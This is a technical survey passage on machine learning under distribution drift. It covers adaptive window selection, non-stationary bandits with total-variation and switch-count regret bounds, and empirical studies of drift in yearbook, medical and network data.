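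The method also depends on noise-free labels. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, even the current target makes about 200 mistakes in 1,000 examples, and a rise in mistakes may only mean that the labels have become noisier.

### Doubling the window

For noisy labels, Hanneke and Yang considered a learner that knows every drift rate and chooses the window that minimizes √(d/m) plus the total drift within the window. They asked whether a learner without this knowledge could do as well, and said that answering this question would be an important step towards using these ideas in practice.

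Mazzetto and Upfal showed in 2023 that it can. In their setting, the examples are independent, and both inputs and labels may change in any way. They measure drift by discrepancy, the largest change in the error rate of any function in H. The learner knows H and a bound A(m) on the statistical error of a window of m examples. This bound is of order √(d/m), plus a term for the probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm works as follows:

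1. Start with m = 1.
2. Compare the error rate of every function in H on the last m examples with its error rate on the last 2m, and find the largest difference.
3. If the difference is at most 4A(m), double m and go back to step 2, unless the record is too short.
4. Otherwise, stop and choose the function in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the last m examples.

A record of a million examples requires at most 19 comparisons. Each comparison reduces to fitting the data with some labels flipped, as described earlier. If the learner can compute the differences only to within a factor of *a*, a modified algorithm's guarantee is worse by a factor of order *a*².

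The same algorithm works for linear regression with squared error if the inputs and the weight vector have length at most 1. The statistical error is then of order 1/√m, regardless of the number of variables.

### Why the learner need not estimate the drift

The learner can tell from the comparisons only whether a longer window is likely to help. In their proof, Mazzetto and Upfal consider what happens when a comparison passes and when it fails.

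1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's observed error rate on the last m examples is within A(m) of its average true error rate over those steps. This holds for all the window lengths in the algorithm at once.
2. Suppose the largest observed difference between the two windows is at most 4A(m). Allowing for chance in both windows, the true averages differ by at most about 5.7A(m), so doubling the window adds at most that much drift error.
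3. Doubling also reduces the statistical error, by about 0.29A(m). The proof therefore tracks 21 times A(m) plus the drift error. The first part falls by about 6.1A(m) and the second rises by at most 5.7A(m), so the sum does not increase.
4. Suppose instead that the observed difference is more than 4A(m). Chance explains at most about 1.7A(m) of it, so the true averages differ by more than 2A(m). At some point in the last 2m steps, the source must then have been more than A(m) away from its present state. A longer window can't have a much better guarantee, so the learner can stop.

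Drift too small for a comparison to detect is at most a few times the statistical error, which the learner has to accept anyway. The learner therefore does not need an estimate of the drift.

The resulting excess error is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all m, of

√(d/m) + largest discrepancy from the present in the last m steps + √(log(log(m + 1)/δ)/m).

The first two terms are the guarantee for a learner that knows how far the source has moved, although any such guarantee also needs a term for δ. Not knowing the drift adds only the inner logarithm in the third term, because the statistical bound must hold for every window length the algorithm might try. There are only about 20 such lengths up to a million, and the logarithm of 20 is 3. If the algorithm tried every length, the logarithm would be 13.8. For a window of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the inner logarithm raises the third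 term from 0.055 to 0.070.

In one passage, Mazzetto and Upfal say the constant in the statistical error is of order d for a class of VC dimension d, but their classification theorem and its proof use √d. The square root is correct, since the statistical error is of order √(d/m). Using d would make the rate under bounded drift d^(2/3)Δ^(1/3), which is 0.1 instead of 0.046 for d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001.

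Helmbold and Long's coin-flipping adversary is consistent with the theorem. Long stretches of its labels all look alike, so the comparisons usually pass and the learner uses most of the record, but the learner's predictions are no better than chance. The bound allows such poor predictions because the source has almost certainly been as far as possible from its present state within the last few steps.

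### Slow drift, jumps and quiet periods

The bound is a minimum over all windows, so it is at least as good as the bound for any one window. If the source moves by at most Δ per step, a window of about (d/Δ²)^(1/3) examples gives the classical rate (dΔ)^(1/3), so the learner achieves this rate without knowing Δ.

Now suppose the source jumped once, 1,000 steps ago, and was otherwise constant. The last 1,000 examples have no drift error, so for d = 10 the bound is of order √(10/1,000) = 0.1, with constants dropped. A longer window includes the jump, which adds a drift term equal to the jump's size, g. With a million examples, the longest window gives a bound of 0.003 + g. If g = 0.01, the bound is 0.013 instead of 0.1, because the old examples are still useful.

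The window of 1,024 examples contains only 24 from before the jump. When the learner compares it with the window of 2,048, the error rates differ by up to about g/2. If this difference is clearly larger than chance would explain, the learner stops enlarging the window. Otherwise, it also uses the older examples.

The bound falls as √(d/k), where k is the number of steps since the last jump. If the source jumps once every 10,000 steps and d = 10, √(d/k) averages about 0.063. One method therefore works for both slow drift and rare jumps, and the learner needn't know which to expect.

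The learner can also do better than one that knows a correct but loose limit on the drift. If the source is constant, its excess error falls as √(d/T) with the number of examples T, apart from the term for δ, whereas a learner that picks its window from the limit gets no benefit from a longer record.

The same can happen even when the limit is exact at every step. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example with thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, where the labels change on two short stretches, each of length Δ/2. The labels on the first stretch differed from the present ones 1, 3, 5, … steps ago, and those on the second differed 2, 4, 6, … steps ago. The distribution moves by Δ at almost every step but is never more than Δ from its present state. With Δ = 0.001 and a million examples, the adaptive bound is of order 0.002, compared with 0.13 for the classical one. The version that Hanneke and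 Yang asked about would not show this improvement, because it adds up the drift of all the steps in the window.

Mazzetto and Upfal use biased coins to prove a lower bound. It implies that if the first two terms sum to less than 1/3, no algorithm can improve on them by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound also applies to jumps because, unlike the lower bound in their density paper, it allows the limits on the source's distance from its present state to rise suddenly.

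The rates leave out large constants here too. Suppose A(m) has a constant of √10 for the class and 1 for the confidence terms, and δ is 0.05. Then 4A(m) exceeds 1/2 for every window up to 4,096 examples. The error rates on the last m and the last 2m examples can differ by at most 1/2, because the smaller window is half of the larger one, so no comparison can fail before m = 8,192. Even if every label flipped at once, the algorithm would not react for about 6,000 steps. A practical version would need lower thresholds, which this proof doesn't cover.

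The method for noisy labels also has a weaker guarantee than counting mistakes when the labels are noise-free. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, its rate is 0.046, while counting mistakes gives about 0.01, ignoring logarithms. So a learner that uses these two methods doesn't need to know the drift rate, but it still has to know whether some function in H fits the data perfectly at each step.

### Distributions that come back

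A window of recent examples can't include useful older examples without also including everything since. Suppose two different sources alternate every 1,000 steps, and the first one returned 100 steps ago. The largest window without drift error has 100 examples, which gives a bound of 0.32 for d = 10. A record of a million examples contains about 500,000 from the first source. If the learner could pick them out, its statistical error would be about 0.0045.

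The lower bound doesn't rule out such an improvement. It applies to the worst source whose past distributions stay within given distances of the present one, and for that source older examples give no further help. A learner that knows the source will return to earlier distributions has more information to use. Bousquet and Warmuth's method uses such returns in the experts setting by restoring weight to experts that did well before. Awasthi and colleagues' method can skip a period, but it needs many examples from each period.

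If the two sources alternate at every step, the adaptive window fails in a different way. Every window of even length contains equal numbers of examples from both sources, so the comparisons detect a difference only by chance. The learner then fits the mixture of the two, which may be a poor approximation of either.

### Estimating the distribution itself

Sometimes the learner has to estimate the whole distribution, such as the share of an online shop's sales that comes from each product. With k possible products, the statistical error in total variation is of order √(k/m). Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling algorithm applies, but the learner must know k, and the set of products can't change.

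*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* removes both requirements. It replaces √(k/m) with a measure that depends on the current distribution, which is the sum of two parts:

- the total probability of all products with probability below 1/m
- 1/√m times the sum of the square roots of the other probabilities.

Suppose a shop sells a million products, but ten equally popular ones make up 99% of sales and the rest share the remaining 1% equally. With k = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, √(k/m) is about 32, which is useless as a bound on a distance that never exceeds 1. The new measure is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, and it can be finite even when there are infinitely many products.

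The learner doesn't know these probabilities, so it estimates the statistical error from the sales in each window. The earlier proof no longer applies, because it relied on the error falling by a known amount when the window doubles. The estimate may even rise, for example if the older sales include many products that the shop no longer stocks.

The new algorithm considers a window only if its estimated statistical error is lower than that of every shorter window it has kept. It compares the window with each of those shorter ones, and stops if it differs from any of them by more than their statistical errors would explain. The guarantee has the same form as before, with the new measure in place of √(k/m) and drift measured in total variation. The proof also requires showing that drift can't change the complexity of the distribution much. If two distributions are 0.01 apart in total variation,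 their values of the new measure differ by at most 0.02.

In their density paper, Mazzetto and Upfal found the best possible rates for smooth densities on a line, but only for a learner that knows how far the source may have drifted since each example was drawn. Their estimator takes a window of recent examples, replaces each one with a small bump, and averages the bumps. For densities with two derivatives and a drift of 0.00001 per step in L2 distance, the best window has about 3,700 examples and the squared error is about 0.0014, ignoring constants. They list finding an algorithm that doesn't need to know the drift as an open problem.

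A formula in the density paper also needs correcting. For a source whose distance from its state i steps ago is at most i^α·Δ, the paper gives the rate (kΔ)^(1/(2α+1)) for k outcomes, but its general theorem implies (k^α·Δ)^(1/(2α+1)), which is lower when α is below 1.

### Examples that depend on one another

The adaptive guarantees described so far require independent examples, but today's temperature or share price depends on yesterday's. Hanneke and Yang allow such dependence if it fades over time, a condition called β-mixing. Their learner uses only every k-th example in its window, so the examples it keeps are almost independent.

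The learner can waste a lot of data. Suppose the total drift stays bounded no matter how long the run lasts, and the dependence between examples k steps apart fades as 1/k. At step one million, the learner takes a window of 100,000 examples and uses every 1,000th, which leaves 100. The average excess error over T steps falls only as T^(−1/6), which is 0.1 after a million steps, ignoring constants.

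The learner doesn't need the individual drift rates, but it must know how fast the total drift grows with T and how fast the dependence fades. The total drift must also grow more slowly than T, which excludes a source that keeps drifting at a constant rate. Hanneke and Yang leave open whether their rate is the best possible.

Kuznetsov and Mohri drop the mixing condition. Their bounds use a form of discrepancy that the learner can estimate from the data, though only under additional assumptions.

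In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) studied learners that weight each past example, again under mixing conditions. The statistical error depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights on m examples give an effective sample size of m, and weights that fall by 0.1% per step give about 2,000.

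Their bound on the statistical error holds for all weightings in a chosen family at once, so the learner can choose the weights after seeing the data, for instance by testing them on past predictions or with a drift detector. The model class may also depend on the weights, so the learner can use a simpler model when it relies on fewer examples. For a predictor that is constant on each of several equal intervals, the best number of intervals grows as the cube root of the effective sample size, from about 10 for 1,000 examples to 100 for a million.

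Brock and Nagler also work out the best window after a jump, for squared error. Consider a linear model with ten parameters and 1,000 examples since the jump. Ignoring constants and logarithms, using only these examples gives an excess error of 10/1,000 = 0.01. Extending the window further back adds a drift error of (g × the share of old examples)², where g is the typical change in the correct prediction. For g = 0.1, the best window has 2,000 examples, half of them from before the jump, and its excess error is 0.005 + 0.0025 = 0.0075. A small share of old examples adds very little drift error because the share is squared, so the best window reaches back beyond the jump even when g is larger, though not as far.

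To find this window, the learner would need to know when the jump happened and how large it was. Brock and Nagler cite Huang and Wang's *A stability principle for learning under nonstationarity* (2025) for a method that selects the window adaptively, with optimal regret guarantees. Brock and Nagler's theorem covers the statistical error of whatever weights the learner selects, but doesn't show that a particular way of selecting them keeps the drift error low. They say the remaining challenge is to relate the selected weights to the drift.

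## Total movement against number of changes

An adaptive window can handle both slow drift and rare jumps, but its error still depends on how the source changes. Two numbers can summarize the change over a run of T steps: the total movement V, which is the sum of the distances between consecutive distributions, and the number of switches S. A source that drifts by 0.00001 at each of 100,000 steps has V = 1 and S close to 100,000. A source that changes completely once, halfway through, also has V = 1, but S = 1.

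Theorists have studied V and S side by side in sequential decision problems, where the learner also chooses what it gets to see.

### Bandit feedback and dynamic regret

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of ten headlines. It learns whether the visitor clicks, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the other nine. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, and call the options arms.

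There are A arms and T rounds. In each round, every arm has a mean reward between 0 and 1. The learner plays one arm and receives a random reward with that arm's mean. Only the means change from round to round. The movement in a round is the largest change in any arm's mean, and V is the sum of these movements.

Dynamic regret is the difference between the mean of each round's best arm and the mean of the arm played, summed over all rounds. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit V and call the limit a variation budget. V can reach this limit through a few sudden changes in the means or through steady drift.

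### Two rates from restarting

Their method restarts a standard algorithm called Exp3 every m rounds. Exp3 is a version of exponential weights for bandit feedback. It divides each observed reward by the probability with which it played that arm, to make up for the rounds in which it played other arms. Over m rounds, its regret against the best fixed arm is about √(Am), ignoring logarithms, even if the rewards change arbitrarily.

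1. There are T/m blocks, so the total regret against the best fixed arm in each block is about T√(A/m).
2. Suppose the means move by a total of v within a block. The arm that was best at the start can lose at most v, and the best mean can rise by at most v. That arm is therefore never more than 2v behind, and over all blocks this adds at most 2mV.
3. The sum is smallest when m is of order A^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (AV)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

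Per round, this is (AV/T)^(1/3). V/T is the average drift per step, so this is the same cube-root rate as in agnostic learning under bounded drift, with the number of arms in place of the VC dimension.

If the learner instead knows when the switches happen, it can restart at each one. The S switches divide the run into S + 1 stretches, and the total regret is largest, about √(A(S + 1)T), when the stretches are equally long. With a fixed number of arms, this is the √(ST) rate.

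Restarting at fixed intervals doesn't achieve this rate when the switch times are unknown. Each switch can cause regret throughout a block of m rounds, so the regret is of order (AS)^(1/3)T^(2/3), as if V were S. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, do better with a sliding window if the arms are clearly different. Their learner computes each arm's average reward over the last m rounds and adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has rarely played. It then plays the arm with the highest total, a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound).

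If a worse arm is always at least g behind the best one, UCB plays it about log m/g² times per window of m rounds. A switch can mislead the learner for about m rounds. With a window of order √(T log T/S), the number of bad plays is therefore of order √(ST log T). Setting the window requires knowing S, and the constant grows as g shrinks. EXP3.S, a bandit version of the fixed-share update, doesn't need a gap, but it also requires knowing S.

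In one of their simulations, the arms had means of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, but the third arm's mean rose to 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. Ordinary UCB, which averages all past rewards, quickly found the improved arm but took a very long time to stop playing it after its mean fell back. If it had played that arm in all 2,000 good rounds, the arm's average reward would have fallen below 0.5 only after another 8,000 plays.

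Under a variation budget, the method of forgetting old data matters less. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that UCB achieves the optimal order of regret with periodic restarts, a sliding window or gradually decreasing weights.

### Neither rate is always smaller

The table compares the two rates for three sources over 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms.

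| Source | S | V | √(ST) | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 99,999 | 1 | 100,000 | 2,150 |
| Ten jumps of size 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 4,640 |
| Ten jumps of size 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The √(ST) rate is uninformative under steady drift, because it is about T and the regret can never exceed T. When every jump has size 1, V equals S, and √(ST) is always the smaller of the two rates.

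With S jumps of size g, the two rates are equal when g is √(S/T). This is also about the smallest jump a learner can detect before the next one, because there are T/S rounds between jumps and an average over that many rounds has noise of about √(S/T). The bound based on the number of jumps is therefore better when the jumps are large enough to detect, and the bound based on total movement is better otherwise.

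### Changes that are just too small to detect

Besbes and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on (AV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) by more than a constant factor if only V is limited. Their worst case uses abrupt changes rather than steady drift. They divide the run into blocks and, in each block, give one randomly chosen arm a mean of 1/2 + ε and the others a mean of 1/2. If ε is about 1/√m, a block of m rounds is too short to find the better arm reliably, and the learner loses about √m per block.

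With V = 1 and T = 100,000, the budget allows about 46 such blocks of 2,150 rounds, with ε = 0.022. The learner loses about 46 per block, or 2,150 in total. This source has about 46 switches, so √(ST) is also about 2,150. Larger changes would be easier to detect, and fewer of them would fit within the budget. Smaller changes would add little loss even if the learner ignored them.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated their method on two arms whose means rose and fell in opposite directions. With V fixed at 3 and runs of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, regret grew about as T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. When V grew as T^0.5, the measured exponent was 0.92, above the predicted 0.83. The theorem bounds worst-case regret only up to a constant factor, so faster growth over a limited range doesn't contradict it. Still, the simulations support the predicted dependence on V less well than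 the dependence on T.

Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, find a sharp difference between gradual changes and bursts in a pricing problem. A seller sets a price in each period and observes a noisy demand that falls linearly with the price. The intercept and slope of the demand line change over time. The seller's regret is the revenue lost relative to someone who knows the intercept and slope.

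Keskin and Zeevi limit the sum of squared parameter changes to B. Squares suit this problem because revenue is nearly flat around the best price, so halving the pricing error reduces the loss to a quarter. If the parameters can change gradually, every pricing policy loses at least on the order of B^(1/3)T^(2/3). If any two distinct parameter values must be at least δ apart, the parameters can change at most about B/δ² times, and a policy given δ loses at most on the order of √T log T.

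They call this somewhat surprising, since a burst can make all the seller's data worthless at once. But a seller can detect a burst and start again, whereas gradual changes may be practically undetectable. Their worst case has about T^(1/3) changes, each with a squared size of about T^(−1/3). For T = 100,000, that is 46 changes, 2,150 periods apart. A seller who misses one loses about 0.022 per period, or 46 before the next change. A seller who tries to detect it has to test prices that seem worse and then learn the new demand line, which also loses about 46 in total.

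The two cases call for different policies. For gradual changes, the seller tests two prices about every T^(1/3) periods and uses only the tests from roughly the last T^(2/3) periods. For bursts, the seller tests about every √T periods and keeps all the data until average demand at a test price has clearly changed, then discards them.

The result compares a fixed number of bursts with a number of small changes that grows with T, so it doesn't show that a single gradual change hurts performance more than a single burst. Because of the logarithm, √T log T is smaller than T^(2/3) only for runs longer than about 24 million periods, with constants set to one. The constant in the bound for bursts also grows as 1/δ², so the advantage disappears as the bursts get smaller.

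### Adapting to unknown V and S

With full information, the learner sees how every arm would have done, so it can detect a change from the data it already receives. With bandit feedback, it sees only the result of the arm it plays, so it has to play arms that look inferior to check whether they have improved.

Garivier and Moulines show how this limits any policy. A policy that rarely plays an inferior arm must have a long stretch in which it hardly plays that arm at all, and the arm could become the best one during that stretch. A policy with regret R when nothing changes therefore has regret of order T/R on some source with two switches. Ordinary UCB has regret of order log T on an unchanging source, so over 100,000 rounds its regret could rise to about 8,700 on a source with two switches, ignoring constants. The best compromise is R = √T, which gives a regret of about 316 in both cases.

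*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) gave the first algorithm with nearly optimal regret, of order √(AST), that doesn't need S as an input. The algorithm estimates which arm is best, then mostly plays that arm and occasionally checks the others. Since smaller changes take longer to detect and the size of the next change is unknown, the algorithm needs checks of many lengths.

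Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits*, achieve both rates at once without knowing S or V. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information (the context), such as the visitor's location, before it chooses, and competes with the best rule for using that information. The distribution of contexts may also change. Their V adds up the changes in the joint distribution of contexts and rewards. They call this total variation, but their formula is the L1 distance.

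Chen and colleagues' algorithm checks for changes with replay phases, in which it temporarily goes back to an earlier policy. In a block 1,024 times as long as the shortest replay, it starts on average 32 of the shortest replays, 8 that are 16 times as long, and 2 that are 256 times as long. The longer replays use policies based on more data, whose regret per round is lower by factors of about 4 and 16, so each length adds about the same total regret. If the results of a replay differ too much from earlier ones, the algorithm restarts from scratch. Chen and colleagues leave open whether replaying old policies also helps when an earlier source returns, as mixing in past weights does for Bousquet and Warmuth.

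*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) turns the idea into a general method called MASTER. It takes an algorithm that works well when the environment hardly changes and starts copies of it at random times, with different planned durations. At any moment, it follows only the active copy with the shortest planned duration. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and longer ones detect smaller changes.

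Hazan and Seshadhri's method instead runs many copies and learns which one predicts best. Wei and Luo explain that this approach can work very well with full information but is suboptimal when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. For most problems they consider, MASTER's regret is of order min(√(ST), V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T), which is optimal even for a learner that knows S and V. For problems with many related options, earlier methods with fixed windows or restarts had regret of order S^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when they knew S.

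*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2022) connects the two rates by counting only significant changes. A change is significant once every arm has fallen behind the best one by more than about √(Am) in total over some stretch of m rounds since the last significant change. Until then, the learner could have kept playing at least one arm with little regret.

The regret is then of order √(ST) with S replaced by the number of significant changes, which can be much smaller than S. Total movement limits this number because, with a fixed number of arms, a significant change within m rounds requires the means to move by at least about 1/√m. There can be at most about V^(2/3)T^(1/3) significant changes in T rounds, and substituting this into √(ST) gives V^(1/3)T^(2/3). For V = 1 and T = 100,000, the limit is about 46, the number of switches in the worst case of Besbes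 and colleagues. Steady drift counts as an occasional change, as in Bartlett and colleagues' conversion of drift into switches.

### What remains without noise

Small changes are hard to detect because of noise, but some of the difficulty remains when rewards are noise-free. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the two costs. Let Q be a limit on the total variance, which adds up the largest variance of any arm in each round. For a learner that knows Q and V, the best possible regret is, up to one logarithmic factor, the smaller of T and

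A + √(AQ) + (AQVT)^(1/3) + √(AT) × min(V, √V).

When the noise is strong, Q is of order T, and the third term gives the usual rate. Without noise, Q is zero and only the first and last terms remain. The last term is the regret from monitoring the arms for changes. A learner can play every arm once at the start of each block of m rounds, then stay with the best one. The checks add about AT/m to the regret and changes within blocks add about 2mV, for a total of order √(AVT) with the best m. For ten arms, V = 1 and 100,000 rounds, the last term is 1,000, compared with about 2,900 for the third term at the highest possible noise.

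If V is well below 1, a noise-free learner can reduce its regret further. After observing each arm once, it can permanently discard every arm that is more than 2V below the best, because such an arm can never become the best. The remaining arms are never more than 4V below the best, so each check adds at most 4V to the regret. For V = 0.01, this reduces the regret from about 110 to about 20, ignoring constants.

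A learner that doesn't know V can't safely discard any arm. Zhang proves that any single policy used for every V must, on some noise-free source, have a regret larger than the best possible for that source's V by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), which is 10 in this example. For a source on which one arm may improve by a known amount, Zhang also finds, up to constants, the trade-off between the regret when nothing changes and the regret when the arm improves. With ten arms and an improvement of size 1, a policy whose regret is at most 100 when nothing changes can have a regret of about 9,200 when the arm improves. Raising the limit from 100 to 950 lowers the 9,200 to about 1,900. The best policy for noisy rewards with low variance remains unknown when the learner knows neither Q nor V.

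Adapting to change can also hurt a learner's performance against the best fixed arm. If losses change in every round, the √(ST) bound is vacuous, but a learner might still do as well as the best fixed arm. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) points out that earlier adaptive methods may sacrifice this static guarantee, and gives one algorithm that achieves both the static and dynamic guarantees when losses are noise-free.

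Neither V nor S measures how far the best choice moves. If all ten headlines lose half their clicks, V may be large, but the best headline stays the same. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) considers choices from a continuous range, such as prices. Alongside V and S, it studies the path length, which is the total distance the comparator's choices move. Another 2025 paper on this problem, *An Optimal Algorithm with Two-Point Feedback*, lets the learner see the loss of two choices per round. It notes that some earlier methods needed a limit on the path length in advance, but this is generally unknown.

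### Three streams compared

The same comparison is possible for classification, where the learner sees every label. This calculation uses 100,000 examples with noisy labels and a class of VC dimension 10, with all constants set to one. The statistical error after k valid examples is then √(10/k), and its average over a stretch of m examples is about 2√(10/m).

| Stream | V | S | Learner | Average excess error |
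|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 1 | 99,999 | window of 2,900 | 0.088 |
| One full jump at the midpoint | 1 | 1 | restarts at the jump | 0.028 |
| Two sources alternating every 100 steps | 999 | 999 | restarts at every switch | 0.63 |
| The same two sources | 999 | 999 | knows which source is active | 0.028 |

For steady drift, the earlier window calculation gives an error of 0.088 once the window is full. With a single jump, each half has 50,000 examples, so the average error is 2√(10/50,000) = 0.028. Both streams have V = 1, but the average error is about three times as large under steady drift.

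The learner reaches the lower figure only if it restarts at the right moment. With a fixed window of 2,900 examples, its statistical error would be 0.059. For 2,900 steps after the jump, the window would contain old examples, which would add about 0.015 to its average error, for a total of about 0.073.

In the alternating stream, a learner that restarts at every switch never has more than 100 examples, and its average error is 2√(10/100) = 0.63. Capping errors at 1 lowers the average to 0.53, which is still useless for yes/no labels. Both V and S are large, so neither rate gives a useful guarantee.

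If the learner is told before each prediction which source is active, it can train a separate function for each source. Each function then gets 50,000 examples, and the average error falls to 0.028, as low as with one jump. The learner needs to be told the source to reach this error. The bound for K distributions doesn't guarantee the same error without that information, because it compares the learner with one fixed function for both sources.

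For weekday and weekend customers, the learner can tell which source is active from a calendar. If the sources have different inputs, the input may reveal the active source. But if they share the same inputs and differ only in their labels, the learner has to infer the active source from the labels it has seen since the last switch, and there are at most 99 of these.

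## Whether real data streams fit the assumptions

Nobody knows the total drift in a real data stream or how many times its distribution switches. Researchers can measure how a model performs on data from later periods, but the result depends on the model, the metric and the averaging method as well as the drift.

### Slow decay, sudden steps and little change

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained networks on all the data up to a given period and tested them on every period before and after it. One of their datasets contains 37,921 American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the networks had to label by sex. The best convolutional networks got about 93% right in the last period they had trained on, but only 79% on average in later ones. The smallest fully connected network's accuracy fell from 69% to 62%. Average accuracy declines steadily with the number of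 years since training, which looks like gradual drift.

Averaging over training years can make a single jump look gradual, though. Suppose a dataset has ten periods and the source changes once, after the fifth. The change separates one of the nine pairs of neighbouring periods, two of the eight pairs that are two periods apart, and all five pairs that are five apart. Average performance therefore falls a little with each extra period between training and testing, even though each model's performance dropped in a single step. A table of results for every pair of training and test periods would show the jump. Wild-Time, an older benchmark, split the same portraits only once, at 1970, so its results can't distinguish a jump from a trend.

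The text models in *Drift Happens* decayed less. On abstracts from 2000 to 2025, most lost about 3 points from an initial score of 97% to 98%. But they all used word representations from RoBERTa, a language model whose training data included text written after the earlier training periods, so the true drift in the language may be larger.

Medical records show clearer steps. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a US Veterans Health Administration score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days. They applied one formula, fitted to 2016 data, to more than five million patients a year. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were then admitted or died was 18–19% for scores from 2016 to 2018, 15.7% for 2019 and about 14% for 2020.

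Kolla and colleagues compare 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so neither comparison includes the largest step, from 2018 to 2019. They link the drift to the pandemic, but follow-up for the 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only its last few weeks. The change between the 2018 and 2019 scores was a fall in admissions and deaths, from 3.9% to 3.1% of patients. The formula did not get worse at ranking patients, as the highest-scoring tenth accounted for 47% of all admissions and deaths for the 2018 scores and 50% for the 2019 scores.

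Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, also found that the answer depends on which score is used. Their model, trained on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, predicts which patients will need a bed. From 2018 to 2023, it ranked a random admitted patient above a random discharged one 87.5% of the time, slightly better than in training. But its forecasts of the number of beds needed were off by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with almost zero in training. Performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, and the worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major COVID wave. Retraining every three or six months reduced the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds a day.

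Elsewhere the change was small or temporary. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, models each trained on one year of Hong Kong records predicted deaths in 2018. The same ranking score was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.881 with 2013 and 0.878 with 2017, so newer data were not always better. *TURBOTEST* (2025) reports that the median error of a model of internet speed tests changed by less than 2% over the two months after its training data ended. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found that errors in forecasts of computer load were mostly constant, with a few sudden rises, one lasting about five weeks.

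A model's score can fall because its training data are out of date or because the task has become harder. Comparing it with a model retrained on recent data helps separate the two causes. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods, with the largest drop when fraud became rarer. The best retrained model reached only 0.22 in the last period, so outdated training data explain little of the decline.

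### Every kind of change in one network

*CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) covers 995 days of traffic on a Czech academic network. The strongest recurring pattern was the academic year, which outweighed the weekly rhythm at 96.8% of institutions. The distribution of the number of connections differed significantly between the first and second years for 82.6% of the series tested. The data also contain abrupt changes, including one from a redesign of the wireless network and one from a two-week partial failure of the measuring equipment, which affected the recorded data but not the traffic itself.

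Retraining greatly reduced forecasting error here. On 40 nearly complete series, the median percentage error of a model trained once, on the first year of data, rose from 25.5% to 123.9% over 20 months. The same kind of model, retrained every 30 days on the latest year of data, stayed near 29.5%.

Distinguishing a trend from a seasonal pattern takes more than one full cycle of data. Total daily traffic grew by about 0.85 terabytes per year, while the summer break reduced it by 5.4 terabytes. Over 40 weeks, the growth is only 0.65 terabytes, less than the uncertainty in the seasonal estimates. Older data helped only if the model could represent the seasonal pattern. For one university, two years of data gave a scaled forecast error of 0.87 with an annual term. Without that term, the error was 1.39, about the same as the 1.37 from 40 weeks of data.

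### What a drift detector detects

A drift detector compares parts of the recent data with each other, or a model's recent errors with its earlier ones, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. After an alarm, the learner usually discards its model and starts again.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that this task is ill-posed. They consider a source whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. A detector that cuts the record in half compares two averages about 5 apart, although the first and last means are 10 apart. Cutting nearer the start brings the first average closer to 0 but moves the second further from 10, and cutting nearer the end does the reverse. The best place to cut depends on the distributions being compared, which are unknown.

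Alarms are also hard to check, because real streams rarely come with a record of when the source changed. Researchers often treat higher accuracy as evidence that a detector found real drift, which Gower-Winter and colleagues call a fallacy. Every alarm triggers retraining on newer data, which may improve accuracy even if the alarm was false. In earlier evaluations, detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point.

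This criticism is less serious for adaptive windows, although they also compare two stretches of data. Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem bounds the error of the function the learner finally uses, whether or not each alarm is correct. The theorem doesn't justify treating the start of the chosen window as the date of a real change.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested 22 methods on 11 streams with between 1,600 and 581,012 examples. They paired four detectors with two simple classifiers and compared these pairings with random forests retrained at fixed intervals without a detector. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest retrained on all past data had a median rank of 3, and the one retrained only on the latest batch had a median rank of 4. No pairing of a detector with a simple classifier had a median rank better than 9.

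Adaptive Random Forest, which has a drift detector for each tree, ranked second. But it could update after every example, while the plain forests had to wait for a batch. When it had to wait too, one of the plain forests beat it on every stream.

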